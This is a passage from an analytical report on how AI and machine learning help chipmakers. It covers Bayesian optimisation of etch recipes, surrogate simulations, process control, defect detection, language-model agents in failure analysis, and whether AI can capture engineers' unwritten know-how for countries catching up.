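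The task was to etch a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide in a single step. A player set 11 parameters, and the simulator returned six measurements and a cross-section picture of the hole. Players could submit several recipes as a batch, and they continued until one recipe met every target. Kanarik and colleagues charged $1,000 per recipe plus $1,000 per batch, based on real costs. They also sampled 35,000 random recipes and found that each had about a 0.003 per cent chance of hitting the target.

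Six process engineers with doctorates played, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. Three people with no relevant experience played too. The engineers submitted four recipes at a time on average, and in 95 per cent of their choices they changed only one or two settings, so that they could tell what had caused the result. They improved quickly at first but slowed near the target, where they struggled to satisfy all six measurements at once. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones for the same progress. The best engineer reached the target for $105,000, which became the benchmark.

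Kanarik and colleagues compared the engineer with three versions of Bayesian optimisation, which had no training and no built-in information about etching. The algorithms used the six measurements but not the pictures. Each run started with 32 recipes spread across the range of settings, after which the algorithm chose one recipe at a time. Kanarik and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times and stopped any run that had cost $105,000 without success. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the engineer.

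They then had the engineer start the work and an algorithm finish it. The algorithm received the engineer's results up to one of five handover points, labelled A (the earliest) to E, and a narrower range of settings that the engineer thought worth searching. The engineer had no say after the handover. The table gives the share of runs that cost less than the engineer working alone.

| Algorithm | No help from the engineer | Handover at point A |
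|---|---|---|
| Algo1 | under 1% | 20% |
| Algo2 | 2% | 43% |
| Algo3 | 11% | 42% |

With a handover at point A, the algorithms still lost to the engineer more often than they won. Costs fell as the handover moved later, until point C, where they were lowest for all three algorithms. They then rose because the engineer was running experiments that an algorithm would have chosen better. With a handover at C, Algo3 reached the target at a median cost of $52,000, just under half the engineer's $105,000.

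A Lam Research slide on these results compares costs of $739,000 for the algorithm, $105,000 for the engineer and $52,000 for the two together. The $739,000 comes from a single run, which Kanarik and colleagues allowed to continue past the cut-off. That run used Algo2, which was not the best algorithm. The typical cost of an algorithm working alone is unknown, because the researchers stopped nearly all the runs. Even so, the $739,000 run cost far less than random guessing, which at the odds they measured would take about 33,000 recipes on average and cost over $30 million.

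### What the game implies for a country short of engineers

At first sight, the result is discouraging for a country with few experienced engineers. The experienced engineer was most useful at the start, when the algorithms had too little data to go on. A country without such people would have to rely on junior engineers for that part, and they would need about twice as many experiments to get as far.

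But part of the expert's contribution can be written down. The narrower range of settings raised the odds that a random recipe would work about ninetyfold, from 0.003 to 0.27 per cent. Learning where to draw such a range takes years, but the result is a short list of numbers that a departing employee could remember. Leaving the slow final tuning to an algorithm also frees the expert to start the next recipe, so a small group of experts could cover more steps.

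Cost would probably not stop a determined government either. If each of a thousand steps cost $739,000 to develop by algorithm alone, the total would be $739 million, less than a tenth of the lowest estimate given earlier for the price of a modern fab.

Time is a harder constraint, and the game's scoring obscures it. At four recipes a batch, $105,000 pays for 21 batches. The $739,000 run needed about 350, because after the opening 32 recipes the algorithm chose one at a time. If a laboratory completed one batch a day, the engineer would finish in three weeks and the algorithm in nearly a year. Because the algorithm runs single recipes, the partnership also saves proportionally less time than money. Suppose the engineer spent $30,000 on six batches and the algorithm then spent $22,000 on 11 single recipes. Together they would take 17 rounds, about a fifth fewer than the engineer's 21. Some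 versions of Bayesian optimisation propose several recipes at once, which would save some of the algorithm's time, but each recipe would then benefit from fewer earlier results.

Kanarik and colleagues say their game resembles a typical job in their industry, in which a chipmaker specifies the target and the toolmaker looks for settings that meet it. So some of the experts who develop the starting point for a new recipe work for toolmakers. A country that loses access to American machines may also lose access to those experts.

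### What a simulated etch leaves out

In the game, a simulator calculated the result of each recipe. A real etcher drifts, its chambers differ from each other, and incoming wafers vary. Kanarik and colleagues list noise and drift among the things that might change the best moment to hand over to the algorithm. They had no way to identify that moment in advance and found point C by trying all five points. An engineer with a real process gets one attempt, and if she hands over too early, the algorithm is more likely to raise the cost than to lower it.

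They adjusted the simulator until it matched the general trends in real etching data, without claiming that it predicted actual results. The abstract of a talk on the project at MRS (2024), a meeting of the Materials Research Society, described the virtual environment as "not precisely predictive". That matters less for comparing players than for making chips, since every player faced the same simulator. But an algorithm that beats an engineer when simulated results change smoothly with the settings might not do so on a real process where they change more abruptly.

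The game also covered only one step. The hole started from an opening 200 nm wide, which is coarse compared with the features of a modern processor, and nobody had to check whether the etch damaged the film underneath or caused problems in a later step. Few people took part, and the $105,000 benchmark comes from one engineer's single attempt.

Other simplifications worked against the algorithms, which started with no knowledge of physics. Researchers can build such knowledge into the model or transfer data from a similar process, which Kanarik and colleagues expect to allow earlier handovers. They also think algorithms may do better when a process only needs retuning, for example after a move to another machine.

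Engineers' distrust of the algorithms could also slow adoption. The algorithms changed many settings at once, gave no reasons, and sometimes made moves that seemed to waste wafers. Overruling such a move may raise costs, but accepting it may not help.

### Bayesian optimisation on real machines

Laboratories have since run the method on physical equipment, usually with fewer settings. The laser-deposition machine described above controlled three. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* covers gallium oxide, a material for high-power electronics. The algorithm tuned four settings of a sputtering machine, which knocks atoms off a solid target so that they land on a heated surface. It aimed to lower the Urbach energy, a measure of crystal disorder that researchers obtain from how the film absorbs light.

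In *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films*, the researchers drew a rule from the algorithm's results, and a person then repeated the search by hand, tuning temperature first and then power, argon flow and oxygen flow in turn. After 58 runs the person had reached 183 millielectronvolts, nearly as good as the algorithm's best, and then refined temperature and oxygen flow together.

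If this happens in other processes, software could turn an engineer's unwritten know-how into rules that are easier to teach newcomers. However, the experiment is weak evidence that this approach saves time, because a careful person could do nearly as well without the algorithm choosing each run. The experiment also had only four settings and one measure of quality, while the Lam game had 11 settings and six measurements.

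*Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025) describes an industrial use of the method, cutting a finished wafer into separate chips. Kanarik and colleagues also cite earlier studies of lithography and sputtering. All of this work concerns individual steps. A sequence of steps that depend on one another would be a harder test, and each trial may take weeks to produce a result.

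### Learned substitutes for simulation

A simulator accurate enough to replace test wafers would change process development more than a better way of choosing which wafers to test. Engineers already use technology computer-aided design (TCAD) software to simulate how a process shapes a device and how the device will behave, but the calculations can take hours or days. Nvidia's *One Giant Leap for AI Physics* describes surrogate models, which are neural networks that learn from many such calculations and then predict new cases in seconds. According to the same announcement, Lam Research is working with Nvidia to speed up plasma reactor simulations.

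SK hynix, a leading South Korean maker of memory chips, has used Nvidia's software to build a surrogate model of etching. *SK하이닉스, 반도체 공정 분석 30배 가속한 비결은 엔비디아 AI* (Park, 2026), a Korean news report, covers a talk that Kim Jung-hwan, a team leader at the company, gave in Seoul on 9 November 2026. Kim said the etching processes his colleagues work on have at least five stages, so there are a huge number of possible conditions but few experimental data. The company trains a model on a small amount of data until it matches the simulator, then uses the model to generate more data. Engineers can try conditions on the model first and make fewer real wafers.

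Park's *삼성전자 "엔비디아 AI로 반도체 시뮬레이션 4000배 가속"* (2026) reports that a Samsung researcher at the same event described cutting a simulation from about a day to about a minute. EconoTimes' *Samsung speeds up chip simulation in collaboration with NVIDIA* (2026) cites a post Nvidia published that day on its Korean partners, which gives a gain of roughly 1,600 times in one Samsung case. Nvidia also gives figures for Applied Materials, an American toolmaker. These figures describe quite different things, though they look alike.

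| Company | What the software calculates | Speed-up | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Heat and deformation in a chip or package | 1,000 to 4,000 times | A learned model, a simpler calculation and graphics processors |
| SK hynix | Heat and mechanical strain in a whole chip | Over 30 times | Many graphics processors in place of a 32-thread conventional one |
| Applied Materials | Surface shape after a process step | Up to 35 times | A learned model of simulation results |

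The largest gains are in simulating heat and bending, which matters greatly for reliability and packaging but does not show an engineer how to etch a hole. The figures are all computing times, and Park's reports of the two Korean talks do not compare the simulations with measured wafers. The gains therefore show that companies can get simulation results sooner, but not that the results are correct.

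In *AI and TCAD for Inverse Design and Defect Discovery* (2026), Wong's group trained a simple model on simulated gallium oxide diodes to infer a diode's physical properties from its electrical behaviour. It did very well on simulated diodes outside its training data, but for real diodes it predicted layers metres thick and more doping atoms than the material has room for. Measurements of real diodes include the effects of defects and noise that the simulation lacked, and the model accounted for these with extreme values of the properties it was trained to predict.

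The group found several remedies. One was to reduce each electrical curve to four main patterns before fitting the model. Another was to add artificial noise to the training data so that the model could not rely on tiny details. The best was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each curve through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it, which forces it to keep only the main features. Trained this way on simulations, the model estimated the properties of real diodes about as well as one that used features chosen by an expert. This is good evidence that simulated data can replace some expertise, though the device was simple and the task was diagnosis rather than finding recipes.

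Wong also objects that many claims of speed-up leave out the computing time needed to produce the training data. One of the group's studies used a training set of 2,000 simulated diodes. If each simulation took an hour, producing the set would take 2,000 machine-hours, and the model would save time only if engineers then needed thousands of predictions. Smaller training sets are possible but less reliable. A model that Wong's group trained on 25 simulated transistors predicted one measure of current with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be perfect), but one measure of capacitance with an R² of only 0.38. With 50 transistors, the R² for capacitance rose to 0.89.

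Chipmakers have less time than most manufacturers to recover that cost. Kim said that SK hynix adopts new equipment and materials for its new products every year, so a model stays accurate for an unusually short time. A company repeating an older node with settled materials might be able to use each model for longer. That would favour followers, provided they had their own measurements to check the model against.

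Etching surrogates also need to become more accurate. *EPreNet*, which presents a neural network that predicts the shape of an etched feature, cites earlier work that predicted etching bias with an average error of just under 15 per cent. Etching bias is the difference between a line's width in the mask and its width in the film. For a bias of 10 nm, that error would be about 1.5 nm. The prediction would be accurate enough to help an engineer rule out bad recipes, but the error would still matter at an advanced node.

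The leaders and their suppliers have been quickest to adopt these tools. In its programme for SEMICON West, a chip industry trade show, Nvidia (2026) named TSMC, Samsung, SK hynix, Micron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. Nvidia calls its pretrained physics models open, so other companies may be able to use them too. But secrecy about advanced processes will still leave outsiders short of good data. Wong cites this secrecy as one reason data on devices and defects are scarce.

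### Language models and generative models

A TCAD simulation starts from a command file, a script that specifies the device's structure, the physical models to use and the quantities to calculate. Writing one takes training, and Wong's group has used language models to do it. SK hynix plans a similar approach called "vibe modelling", in which a researcher describes a simulation in ordinary words and AI builds it. Samsung wants AI to build simulation models and check their results. Testing these simulations doesn't require making a wafer, but a script that runs without errors may still describe the wrong physics.

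The skilled part is calibration, which means adjusting the physical constants in the simulator until its output matches measured devices. Wong says only experienced engineers do this well. The group has automated it for a gallium oxide diode, with a neural network that includes physical equations. A lagging chipmaker could use a language model to get started with the software, but it would still need measurements from its own wafers to calibrate against. (Models that have studied semiconductor texts and engineers' notes raise a different question, about capturing know-how.)

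Generative models go further and propose the mask, the device or the recipe itself. Banad and Sharif (2026) argue in *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing* that the methods behind image generators suit this job badly. A mask that is only 95 per cent valid has to be scrapped, while an image with small flaws is still useful. A model trained on old mask patterns learns what masks look like but not what a lithography machine can print, so it may draw a normal-looking pattern with lines too narrow to appear on the wafer. Language models that suggest recipes can make the same kind of mistake by proposing a step that the fab's machines cannot carry out.

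The usual remedy is to generate many candidates and reject the bad ones with a physics simulator. Banad and Sharif object that this uses a lot of computing power and leaves the model just as likely to fail on the next attempt. They prefer to let a simulator steer the model as it generates, or to restrict the model to designs that obey the rules. They cite models that design light-guiding structures under the equations of electromagnetism, and mask-making software with built-in limits on printability. Their objection is a little too strong, because engineers can retrain a model on its rejected candidates, and Bayesian optimisation learns from bad recipes in much the same way.

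Banad and Sharif's article relies on other people's studies and reports no new wafer experiments. They also assume that the relevant physics is known well enough to build into a model. That is more plausible for light passing through a mask than for plasma chemistry, where Lam's own engineers could get their simulator to match only the general trends in real data. Banad and Sharif accept that even with such a model, engineers would still have to qualify every mask and recipe on real equipment before production.

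## What AI has done for yield and engineering in working fabs

After a fab settles its recipes, it still has to make hundreds of machines treat every wafer alike and find out why some chips fail. Chipmakers now use machine learning in most of this work. Nvidia (2026) announced on 1 June that TSMC was using its processors and software to compute masks, simulate materials, control machines, schedule production and look for defects. Nvidia sells these tools, and its announcement gives figures only for masks and simulation. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, praised the programme in it but gave no figures.

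### Computing the masks

Light spreads as it passes through a photomask, and DUV scanners print lines much narrower than the wavelength of their light. A mask that copied the circuit design exactly would therefore print rounded corners and lines that end too soon. Software corrects for this by distorting the mask pattern, for example by adding small blocks at the corners. It calculates what a trial mask would print, compares the result with the intended pattern and adjusts the edges, repeating until the match is good enough. A single layer can hold billions of shapes, so a large cluster of conventional processors may need days for one mask.

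Graphics processors can do the same calculation faster. According to Nvidia, they improve the cost effectiveness or cycle time of this work at TSMC by 20 to 50 per cent over conventional processors, for the same cost of ownership. Samsung (2025) reports a twentyfold gain in performance with the same Nvidia software but gives no baseline. Both figures could be right, since a system that was 20 times as fast and cost 15 times as much to own would provide a third more computing per dollar. The smaller figure is the better measure of the benefit, because any chipmaker could have gone faster by buying more conventional processors.

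Faster computing shortens the wait each time engineers revise a mask. A fab that uses multi-patterning in place of EUV has more masks to compute, so it would benefit more often. But the calculation relies on a model of how the resist and the etch behave in that particular fab. Engineers fit this model to measurements of printed test patterns, and more computing power will not correct a poor fit. Nvidia's other figure, chemistry simulations that run 50 times faster on average, concerns choosing materials for future processes.

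### Predicting measurements and adjusting machines

Measuring a wafer ties up an expensive machine, so fabs measure only a sample. A processing machine that drifts between measurements can spoil many wafers before anybody notices. In virtual metrology, a model learns from past wafers how a processing machine's sensor readings, such as pressure and temperature, relate to the measured result, and then estimates the result for unmeasured wafers.

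In *Analytics and AI Helping Transformation*, Safa (2025), a vice president at Intel, gave an example in which the company's software used polishing data to predict a map of a wafer about 18 hours before the real measurement arrived. The software made another map from lithography data about an hour before the measurement. A polisher that treats 30 wafers an hour would process 540 in 18 hours, so a correct early warning could save hundreds of wafers. However, Safa showed only one example and no error rate, and frequent false alarms would reduce output if engineers stopped good machines in response.

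Fabs also use each measurement to adjust how they process the next wafer. Suppose a polisher should thin a film from 700 nm to 500 nm, and its controller uses an estimated removal rate of 5 nm a second. The polisher runs for 40 seconds and leaves 508 nm, because pad wear has cut the true rate to 4.8 nm a second. The controller moves its estimate halfway, to 4.9, in case the measurement was a fluke. If the next film arrives 710 nm thick, the controller sets a time of 210 / 4.9 = 42.9 seconds, and the polisher leaves about 504 nm. At the original 40 seconds, it would have left 518 nm.

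Fabs have used simple controllers of this kind for decades, in place of fixed recipes that engineers corrected by hand. Machine learning replaces the single removal rate with a model that also uses data on recent wafers, the pressures applied, and the particular polishing head and pad. Safa reported that such controllers reduced variability in polishing by 15 to 30 per cent, apparently compared with conventional controllers. He gave a range of 10 to over 60 per cent for a wider set of adjustments that used both simple and learned models.

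One slide also shows simulated improvements of 42 per cent for conventional control and 23 per cent for the machine-learning version. It is unclear whether the 23 per cent comes on top of the 42. Even if it does, conventional control accounts for most of the gain.

Cutting variability helps more than these percentages suggest. Engineers judge a step by an index called Cpk, the distance from the average result to the nearest permitted limit, divided by three standard deviations. Intel aims for a Cpk above 1.33, which puts the nearest limit at least four standard deviations from the average. At a Cpk of 1, about 2,700 results in a million fall outside the limits, assuming the average is midway between them and the results follow a bell curve. Reducing the standard deviation by 30 per cent raises the Cpk to 1.43 and leaves about 18 in a million outside.

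TSMC applies the same idea on a much larger scale. Nvidia says its software helps TSMC condense hundreds of thousands of process parameters, across thousands of steps, into a set of precise inputs for its models. Nvidia calls the resulting cut in variation "significant" but gives no number.

### Finding defects and their causes

People used to look for many defects by eye. Combe (2025) says in *Smart manufacturing at Micron* that the American memory maker takes 30 to 40 photographs of each wafer during lithography, and that people scanning them could miss flaws when their eyes were tired. Image-recognition software now searches the photographs for scratches, bubbles and holes near the edge, and can raise an alert within seconds. Another system sorts millions of defects a year by type, which technicians used to do by hand. Micron also puts microphones near pumps and robots. Software learns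 their normal sound over several weeks and warns engineers when a new pitch appears.

Nvidia says TSMC has improved its detection of nanometre-scale defects in a similar way, but again gives no figure. Public measurements are scarce, but *SemiFA* (Kaushik, 2026) reports one for wafer maps, which show where the failed chips lie on a wafer. Kaushik, of the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, trained a classifier on 790 maps and tested it on 140 others. It assigned 92.1 per cent of the test maps to the correct one of nine classes, and 90 per cent when he trained it again. About a third of the maps were computer-generated, because no public collection covered scratches, particle contamination or cracked edges. The classifier labelled five of the 131 defective test maps as clean, which is the costliest kind of error in a fab.

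After finding a defect, engineers still have to work out which machine caused it, usually by comparing the routes of good and bad wafers. Suppose 20 of 200 wafers show a ring of failed chips, and one of eight etchers processed 18 of those 20. By chance it would have processed two or three, so the engineers inspect that etcher. But a wafer visits hundreds of machines. If software checks 5,000 combinations of machine and step with a test that gives one false alarm in a thousand, it will flag about five by mistake. Someone then has to judge which of the flagged machines could physically produce a ring.

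Until recently, engineers did the searching too. Intel's *Improve Manufacturing Yield Analysis with AI* says that they lacked the time to review every wafer, that their accuracy depended on their experience, and that fabs were slow to share what they had learned. Intel's software now searches automatically for failing tools, mismatches between machines and shifts in settings, and Intel says yield engineers then receive the results to investigate further.

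The same data can show which chips are likely to fail later. This matters most when several chips share a package, because one bad chip can ruin the rest. In a package of eight chips, raising each chip's chance of being good from 97 to 99 per cent raises the share of working packages from 78 to 92 per cent. Safa credits Intel's prediction system with a yield gain of about 10 per cent on multi-chip products.

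### Simulating the factory

A digital twin is a simulated copy of a fab that engineers can use to test changes before making them on the real floor. It usually models the layout of the machines and the movement of wafers, robots and people, but not the chemistry inside each machine. According to Nvidia, TSMC is still only "exploring" a twin called FabTwin for comparing machine layouts before installation.

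Samsung says it is building digital twins that can test changes and help predict maintenance needs. SK hynix tests layouts and the flow of materials virtually, without interrupting production. IEEE ComSoc's *SK Telecom applies digital twins to SK Hynix semiconductor fabs* says SK Telecom, a sister company, completed a trial in 2025 and plans a phased roll-out. In an October announcement, Nvidia (2025) gave faster production ramp-up as one purpose of the SK hynix twin. None of these companies has published a measured saving. A twin could help a lagging chipmaker lay out a new building sooner, but it would not show the staff how to make the process work.

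Scheduling software may do more for the process. Wafers return to the same scanners dozens of times, and thousands of them compete for each machine. The average time a wafer spends in the fab follows from a simple rule:

time in the fab = wafers in progress / wafers finished per day

A fab that has 90,000 wafers in progress and finishes 1,000 a day takes an average of 90 days to finish each one. If a better schedule cuts the number in progress by 10 per cent without reducing output, the time falls to 81 days, and engineers get test results nine days sooner. Fabs already let urgent test wafers go ahead of others, so the saving in process development would be smaller. Nvidia says faster scheduling on its processors has brought "notable improvements" in productivity at TSMC, but it does not say how large they are.

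### What the chipmakers' figures measure

SK hynix, Micron and Intel have given more figures than TSMC. They mainly use these tools, but they have their own reasons to make AI look good. Doh Seung-yong, who runs digital transformation at SK hynix, gave one of the company's figures at Nvidia's developer conference, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030* (2026). Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025) covers his earlier work on production lines for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that AI processors use. Combe's case study also advertises Micron's memory. The Korean news report *인텔 팹에 들어간 '에이전틱 AI'…이상 감지 30% 단축·750만 달러 절감* (Lee, 2026) describes AI agents that Intel built on Seeq's software.

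| Company and use | Reported gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix, maintenance and defect analysis | Over 50% less time | Not stated |
| SK hynix, high-bandwidth memory lines | 31% more productivity at bottlenecks, 21% better yield in critical steps | Not stated |
| Micron, all manufacturing | 4% more machine availability, 1 million work hours saved a year, half the scrap, half the time to market | Its own data from 2016 to 2025 |
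| Intel, critical fab facilities | Anomalies found 30% sooner, $7.5 million a year saved in one case | Before the agents |

Micron's scrap took nine years to halve, a fall of about 7 per cent a year, and much else changed at the company in that time, including its machines. The million hours saved are about a year's work for 500 full-time employees. More than 14,000 people at Micron use its yield-management software, so even if all the savings came from that group, they would amount to less than 4 per cent of its annual working time.

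Intel's agents monitor the systems that keep a fab running, such as power and water, and Intel (2026) says people still oversee the agents. The savings of $7.5 million a year are less than a thousandth of the cost of a $10 billion fab, and finding cooling faults sooner does not teach anyone how to make better transistors.

SK hynix mainly wants more output. Doh told a conference audience in March 2026 that new fabs take a long time to build and ramp up, so the company also had to get more from its existing fabs (The Korea Times, 2026). The company wants a fab that largely runs itself by 2030. Several chipmakers also plan to use robots. *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* (Wang, 2026) reports that Samsung has set up a team to automate work that still depends heavily on engineers. *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*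 (Uko, 2026) reports that the three companies are working together on a common standard for charging fab robots.

### Language-model agents

When a finished chip fails, failure analysts image it, cut it open and try to work out why. They also search old reports for similar cases, and companies are trying to automate this search with language models. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (Dobrovsky, Schekotihin and Burmer, 2025) describes an agent built at Infineon, a German chipmaker. An engineer types a question, such as how to proceed after finding a void in a chip's plastic casing. The model chooses a tool, such as a search of past failure reports or the company wiki, and uses the results to decide whether to search again.

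The researchers tested many versions of the agent on 15 questions, in more than 2,000 runs. Another language model compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it from 1 to 5. Average scores were mostly between 2 and 3, and the best version reached 3.6. That version ran on Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023. The judge was the same model, so it may have favoured answers in its own style. At first, scores depended more on how clear the question was and whether the records contained the answer than on changes to the agent. Extra tools for reasoning about causes did not consistently help.

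Infineon put the agent on its internal cloud as a proof of concept, but Dobrovsky and colleagues did not test whether it saved engineers time. Current models are far more capable than the ones they used, so the scores probably understate what such an agent could do now, though it still could not find a cause that nobody had recorded.

Kaushik's system goes further and writes the whole report. One agent describes the defect, another proposes causes from machine logs and similar past cases, a third rates the severity, and a fourth suggests changes to the recipe. This takes 48 seconds, while an expert needs several hours to review the images and write a report. Kaushik calls this a speed-up of 150 to 300 times. However, a full investigation takes days or weeks, mostly because of the physical work, which the software does not do.

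The reports are also largely untested. Kaushik used five cases, wrote the machine logs himself and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade the proposed causes. Adding the logs and past cases to a description of the defect raised the average grade from 2.74 to 3.60 out of 5. Adding only the logs raised it slightly more, to 3.73. The answers scored lowest on whether an engineer could act on them, with an average of 2.4 for the full system. No engineer graded the reports, and Kaushik did not know the true causes because the cases were partly invented.

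Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), one of whom works at Samsung, tested models on real industrial data in *Automating Code Generation for Semiconductor Equipment Control from Developer Utterances with LLMs*. They collected 271 requests for code that controls memory-testing machines, each with a correct answer checked by experts. The code is in a specialised language that rarely appears in public. Without examples, two in-house models matched the correct code exactly less than 2 per cent of the time. They reached 28 to 29 per cent when shown similar requests with their answers, and 32 to 33 per cent with the best method, which first gave them examples ordered from easy to hard.

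Exact matching is a strict standard, because code can differ slightly and still work. The rise from 2 to 28 per cent is more informative. Most of the improvement came from a company's own archive of solved problems, which a newcomer would not have.

Intel's Safa reported about 90 per cent accuracy for a language model that answers questions from some 750,000 internal documents, including manuals, service tickets and wiki pages. He did not describe the test. Intel was also developing models to help staff respond to machine errors, and in April 2025 it forecast that they would raise machine availability by 4 to 7 per cent.

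### What still falls to engineers

Hutcheson, a veteran analyst at the research firm TechInsights, argues in *AI in the Semiconductor Industry* (2025) that fabs have used AI for decades for scheduling, diagnosis and early detection of machine failures. He adds that it is "hard to find anyone replacing engineers with AI". In his view, the most successful projects started with engineers who had a problem to solve.

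His best example is AMD, an American chip company that ran its own fabs until 2009. In the 1990s it let software adjust the machines across an entire fab in Austin, Texas, while the manager of another fab refused to allow computers in. Hutcheson says AMD soon closed its Silicon Valley production fabs because Austin was making more than all of them together. He calls this a perfect controlled test, but fabs at different sites also differ in age, machines and staff. Still, if automatic control explains even part of the difference in output, chipmakers had much of the benefit long before the current AI wave, and a follower could get it with fairly old methods.

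Two Intel engineers, Desineni and Tuv, take a similar view. They credit AI with gains in yield, cost and productivity but warn that "AI is not magic". They also say its results are more precise, especially compared with those of a less experienced engineer. A country short of experienced staff could therefore gain more from such tools than TSMC does, if it had the data to run them.

Even the largest companies struggle to bring their data together. Safa said the main challenge was making all of Intel's data easily accessible. Intel then held 740 petabytes and expected to hold nearly an exabyte (a million terabytes) by 2026. Each machine records its readings in its own way, and someone has to link the readings for each wafer before a model can compare an etch with a test result from weeks later.

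Fabs also have to learn when to trust the software. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, reports that SK hynix has begun putting AI agents on its packaging lines in the Korean city of Cheongju and expected to finish testing their reliability by the end of 2026. The company has tied the performance targets of staff who approve machines to successful use of AI software. That will speed up adoption, but it also gives those employees a reason to judge the software generously. An Hyun-jun, a doctoral researcher at the Korean university KAIST, told an audience that automating a chip-design task takes a few days to two weeks, while checking the results properly takes about three months (Park and Hwang, 2026, *"HBM 설계도 AI가 돕는다"…김정호 교수, 반도체 연구실의 변화 공개*).

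Defect classifiers, like SK hynix's etching models, go out of date as a fab changes, and engineers then have to label new examples and retrain them. Micron has automated much of the retraining because it would otherwise never have enough data scientists to keep up. Intel says that a robot photographs its test equipment, and a technician reviews every fault the robot flags before the result is used to train the model. Better software has not removed the need for better instruments. Kwon (2026) reports in *삼성·SK, 반도체 수율 확보 총력…'분석실' 대거 업그레이드* that Samsung and SK hynix are buying new inspection and analysis machines to secure yields on advanced chips.

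### New nodes and mature ones

Most of the gains described so far come from processes that already work. Higher machine availability, less scrap and faster maintenance lower the cost of running a fab at any node. To catch up sooner, a follower needs AI to shorten yield learning on a process that is new to it.

Micron offers the best evidence that AI can improve yield in working fabs. In its *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), the company says its newest memory generation, called 1γ, reached mature yields 50 per cent faster than the one before, which could mean in half the time or in two-thirds of it. Over the previous year, Micron had also analysed five times as many wafer images and doubled the useful data it collected from its machines, and it says both improved yield. It does not say how much of the faster start was due to AI. In December 2025, it said yields had ramped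 progressively faster over several generations, so at least part of the improvement continued an older trend.

The cause of Intel's recovery at 18A, its newest node in volume production, is harder to identify. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in May 2026 that yields were improving by 7 to 8 per cent a month, according to TrendForce's *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected* (2026). If each gain is relative to the previous month's yield, yield would double in about ten months. By July the cost of Intel's main 18A chip had fallen by about half since the start of the year. Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) attributes the lower cost of its wafers to better yields, shorter cycle times and larger volumes.

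According to Fintool, Tan said he asked for help from friends at PDF Solutions, which sells software for analysing yield data, and KLA, which makes inspection machines. Machine learning may have contributed through their products. TechInsights credits Intel's yield management and new leadership for the improvement. Tan called the yields he inherited "quite poor", so Intel also had a lot of room to improve.

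These tools are harder to apply to new nodes, because a new process has produced few wafers for a model to learn from, compared with millions for a mature one. It also keeps generating defects that nobody has labelled. Faster analysis shortens only the diagnosis part of each round. If a full run takes 12 weeks in the fab and two weeks to diagnose, halving the diagnosis time, as SK hynix says it has done for some tasks, shortens the round from 14 weeks to 13, or about 7 per cent. If engineers run wafers through only part of the sequence for two weeks, the same improvement shortens the round from four weeks to three. The gain would be larger if learning more from each wafer also let engineers fix more faults per round and so need fewer rounds. Micron's results are consistent with this, but Micron already knew how to make the previous generation, and a follower would start without that experience.

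## Whether AI can capture know-how that engineers have not written down

A follower could use AI to gain the leader's know-how in two ways. AI could study records of what skilled people did and infer the judgement behind their actions, but the leaders own the best records. Or the follower could use AI to run experiments until it discovers what the leader's experts know. This requires only the follower's own machines, wafers and time, but it may require a lot of them.

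### Learning from what experts did

People often cannot explain a skill, but software can sometimes learn it from records of their work, though only if a person or a sensor recorded what prompted each decision. Suppose an engineer lengthens an etch by two seconds for the first few batches after every chamber cleaning and has never told anyone. The machine's log holds the time of each cleaning and each change to the recipe, so software could find the habit after a few dozen cleanings and state it as a rule. If she instead lengthens the etch whenever the coating on the chamber wall looks dull, the log holds her changes but not the reason for them.

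*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on mathematics tutoring. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 320 online chats in which a young pupil makes a mistake. Each chat had two replies, one from a novice tutor and one from an expert teacher. Asked to extract the experts' thinking, GPT-4o wrote an eight-step guide that included identifying the mistake, acknowledging the pupil's effort and asking a question that leads the pupil to the answer.

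Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step guide. This let Cho and colleagues compare what the model inferred from experts' behaviour with what experts could explain. They recruited 500 people online who had never tutored mathematics and divided them into five groups, four of which received a guide. Each person replied to five pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and Cho and colleagues compared each score with that of an expert's reply to the same mistake.

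| Guidance the novices received | Average points behind the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Guide from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written without seeing any chats | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's guide from the chats, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's guide from the chats, any length | −0.09 |

Novices with the last guide did about as well as the experts, and clearly better than novices with the experts' own account. Nearly all of their advantage over those other novices was in how caring their replies were, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. About 60 per cent of the replies from the best group opened with something like "Great job", compared with 40 per cent in the group whose guide came from GPT-4o alone.

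In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself. General teaching tips from a college and from a university then worked about as well overall as the guide from the chats, though the guide led to more useful replies, by 0.4 points against the college's tips and 0.6 against the university's. So the model did learn something about teaching mathematics from the experts, but less than the paper's title suggests. GPT-4o's grading is also less reliable than it looks. When eight experienced tutors scored a sample of replies, their ratings correlated closely with GPT-4o's on caring (0.79) but only moderately on usefulness (0.54).

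This is much harder in a fab. The chat contains nearly everything the tutor had to go on, whereas an engineer may be reacting to a noise, a colleague's remark or the memory of a problem from three years ago. A judge can score a tutor's reply at once, but the effect of an engineer's decision appears in the yield weeks later, mixed with the effects of many other decisions. GPT-4o had also been trained on a great deal of writing about teaching before it was given any of the chats, and much less has been published about 2 nm processes.

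Other results from the study may carry over better. The guides' quality rose as the model saw more chats and then levelled off, so an archive of a few hundred decisions might be enough for one narrow judgement. A weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, produced guides that did not help, so a company that tried this with poor models a few years ago and gave up might get a different result now.
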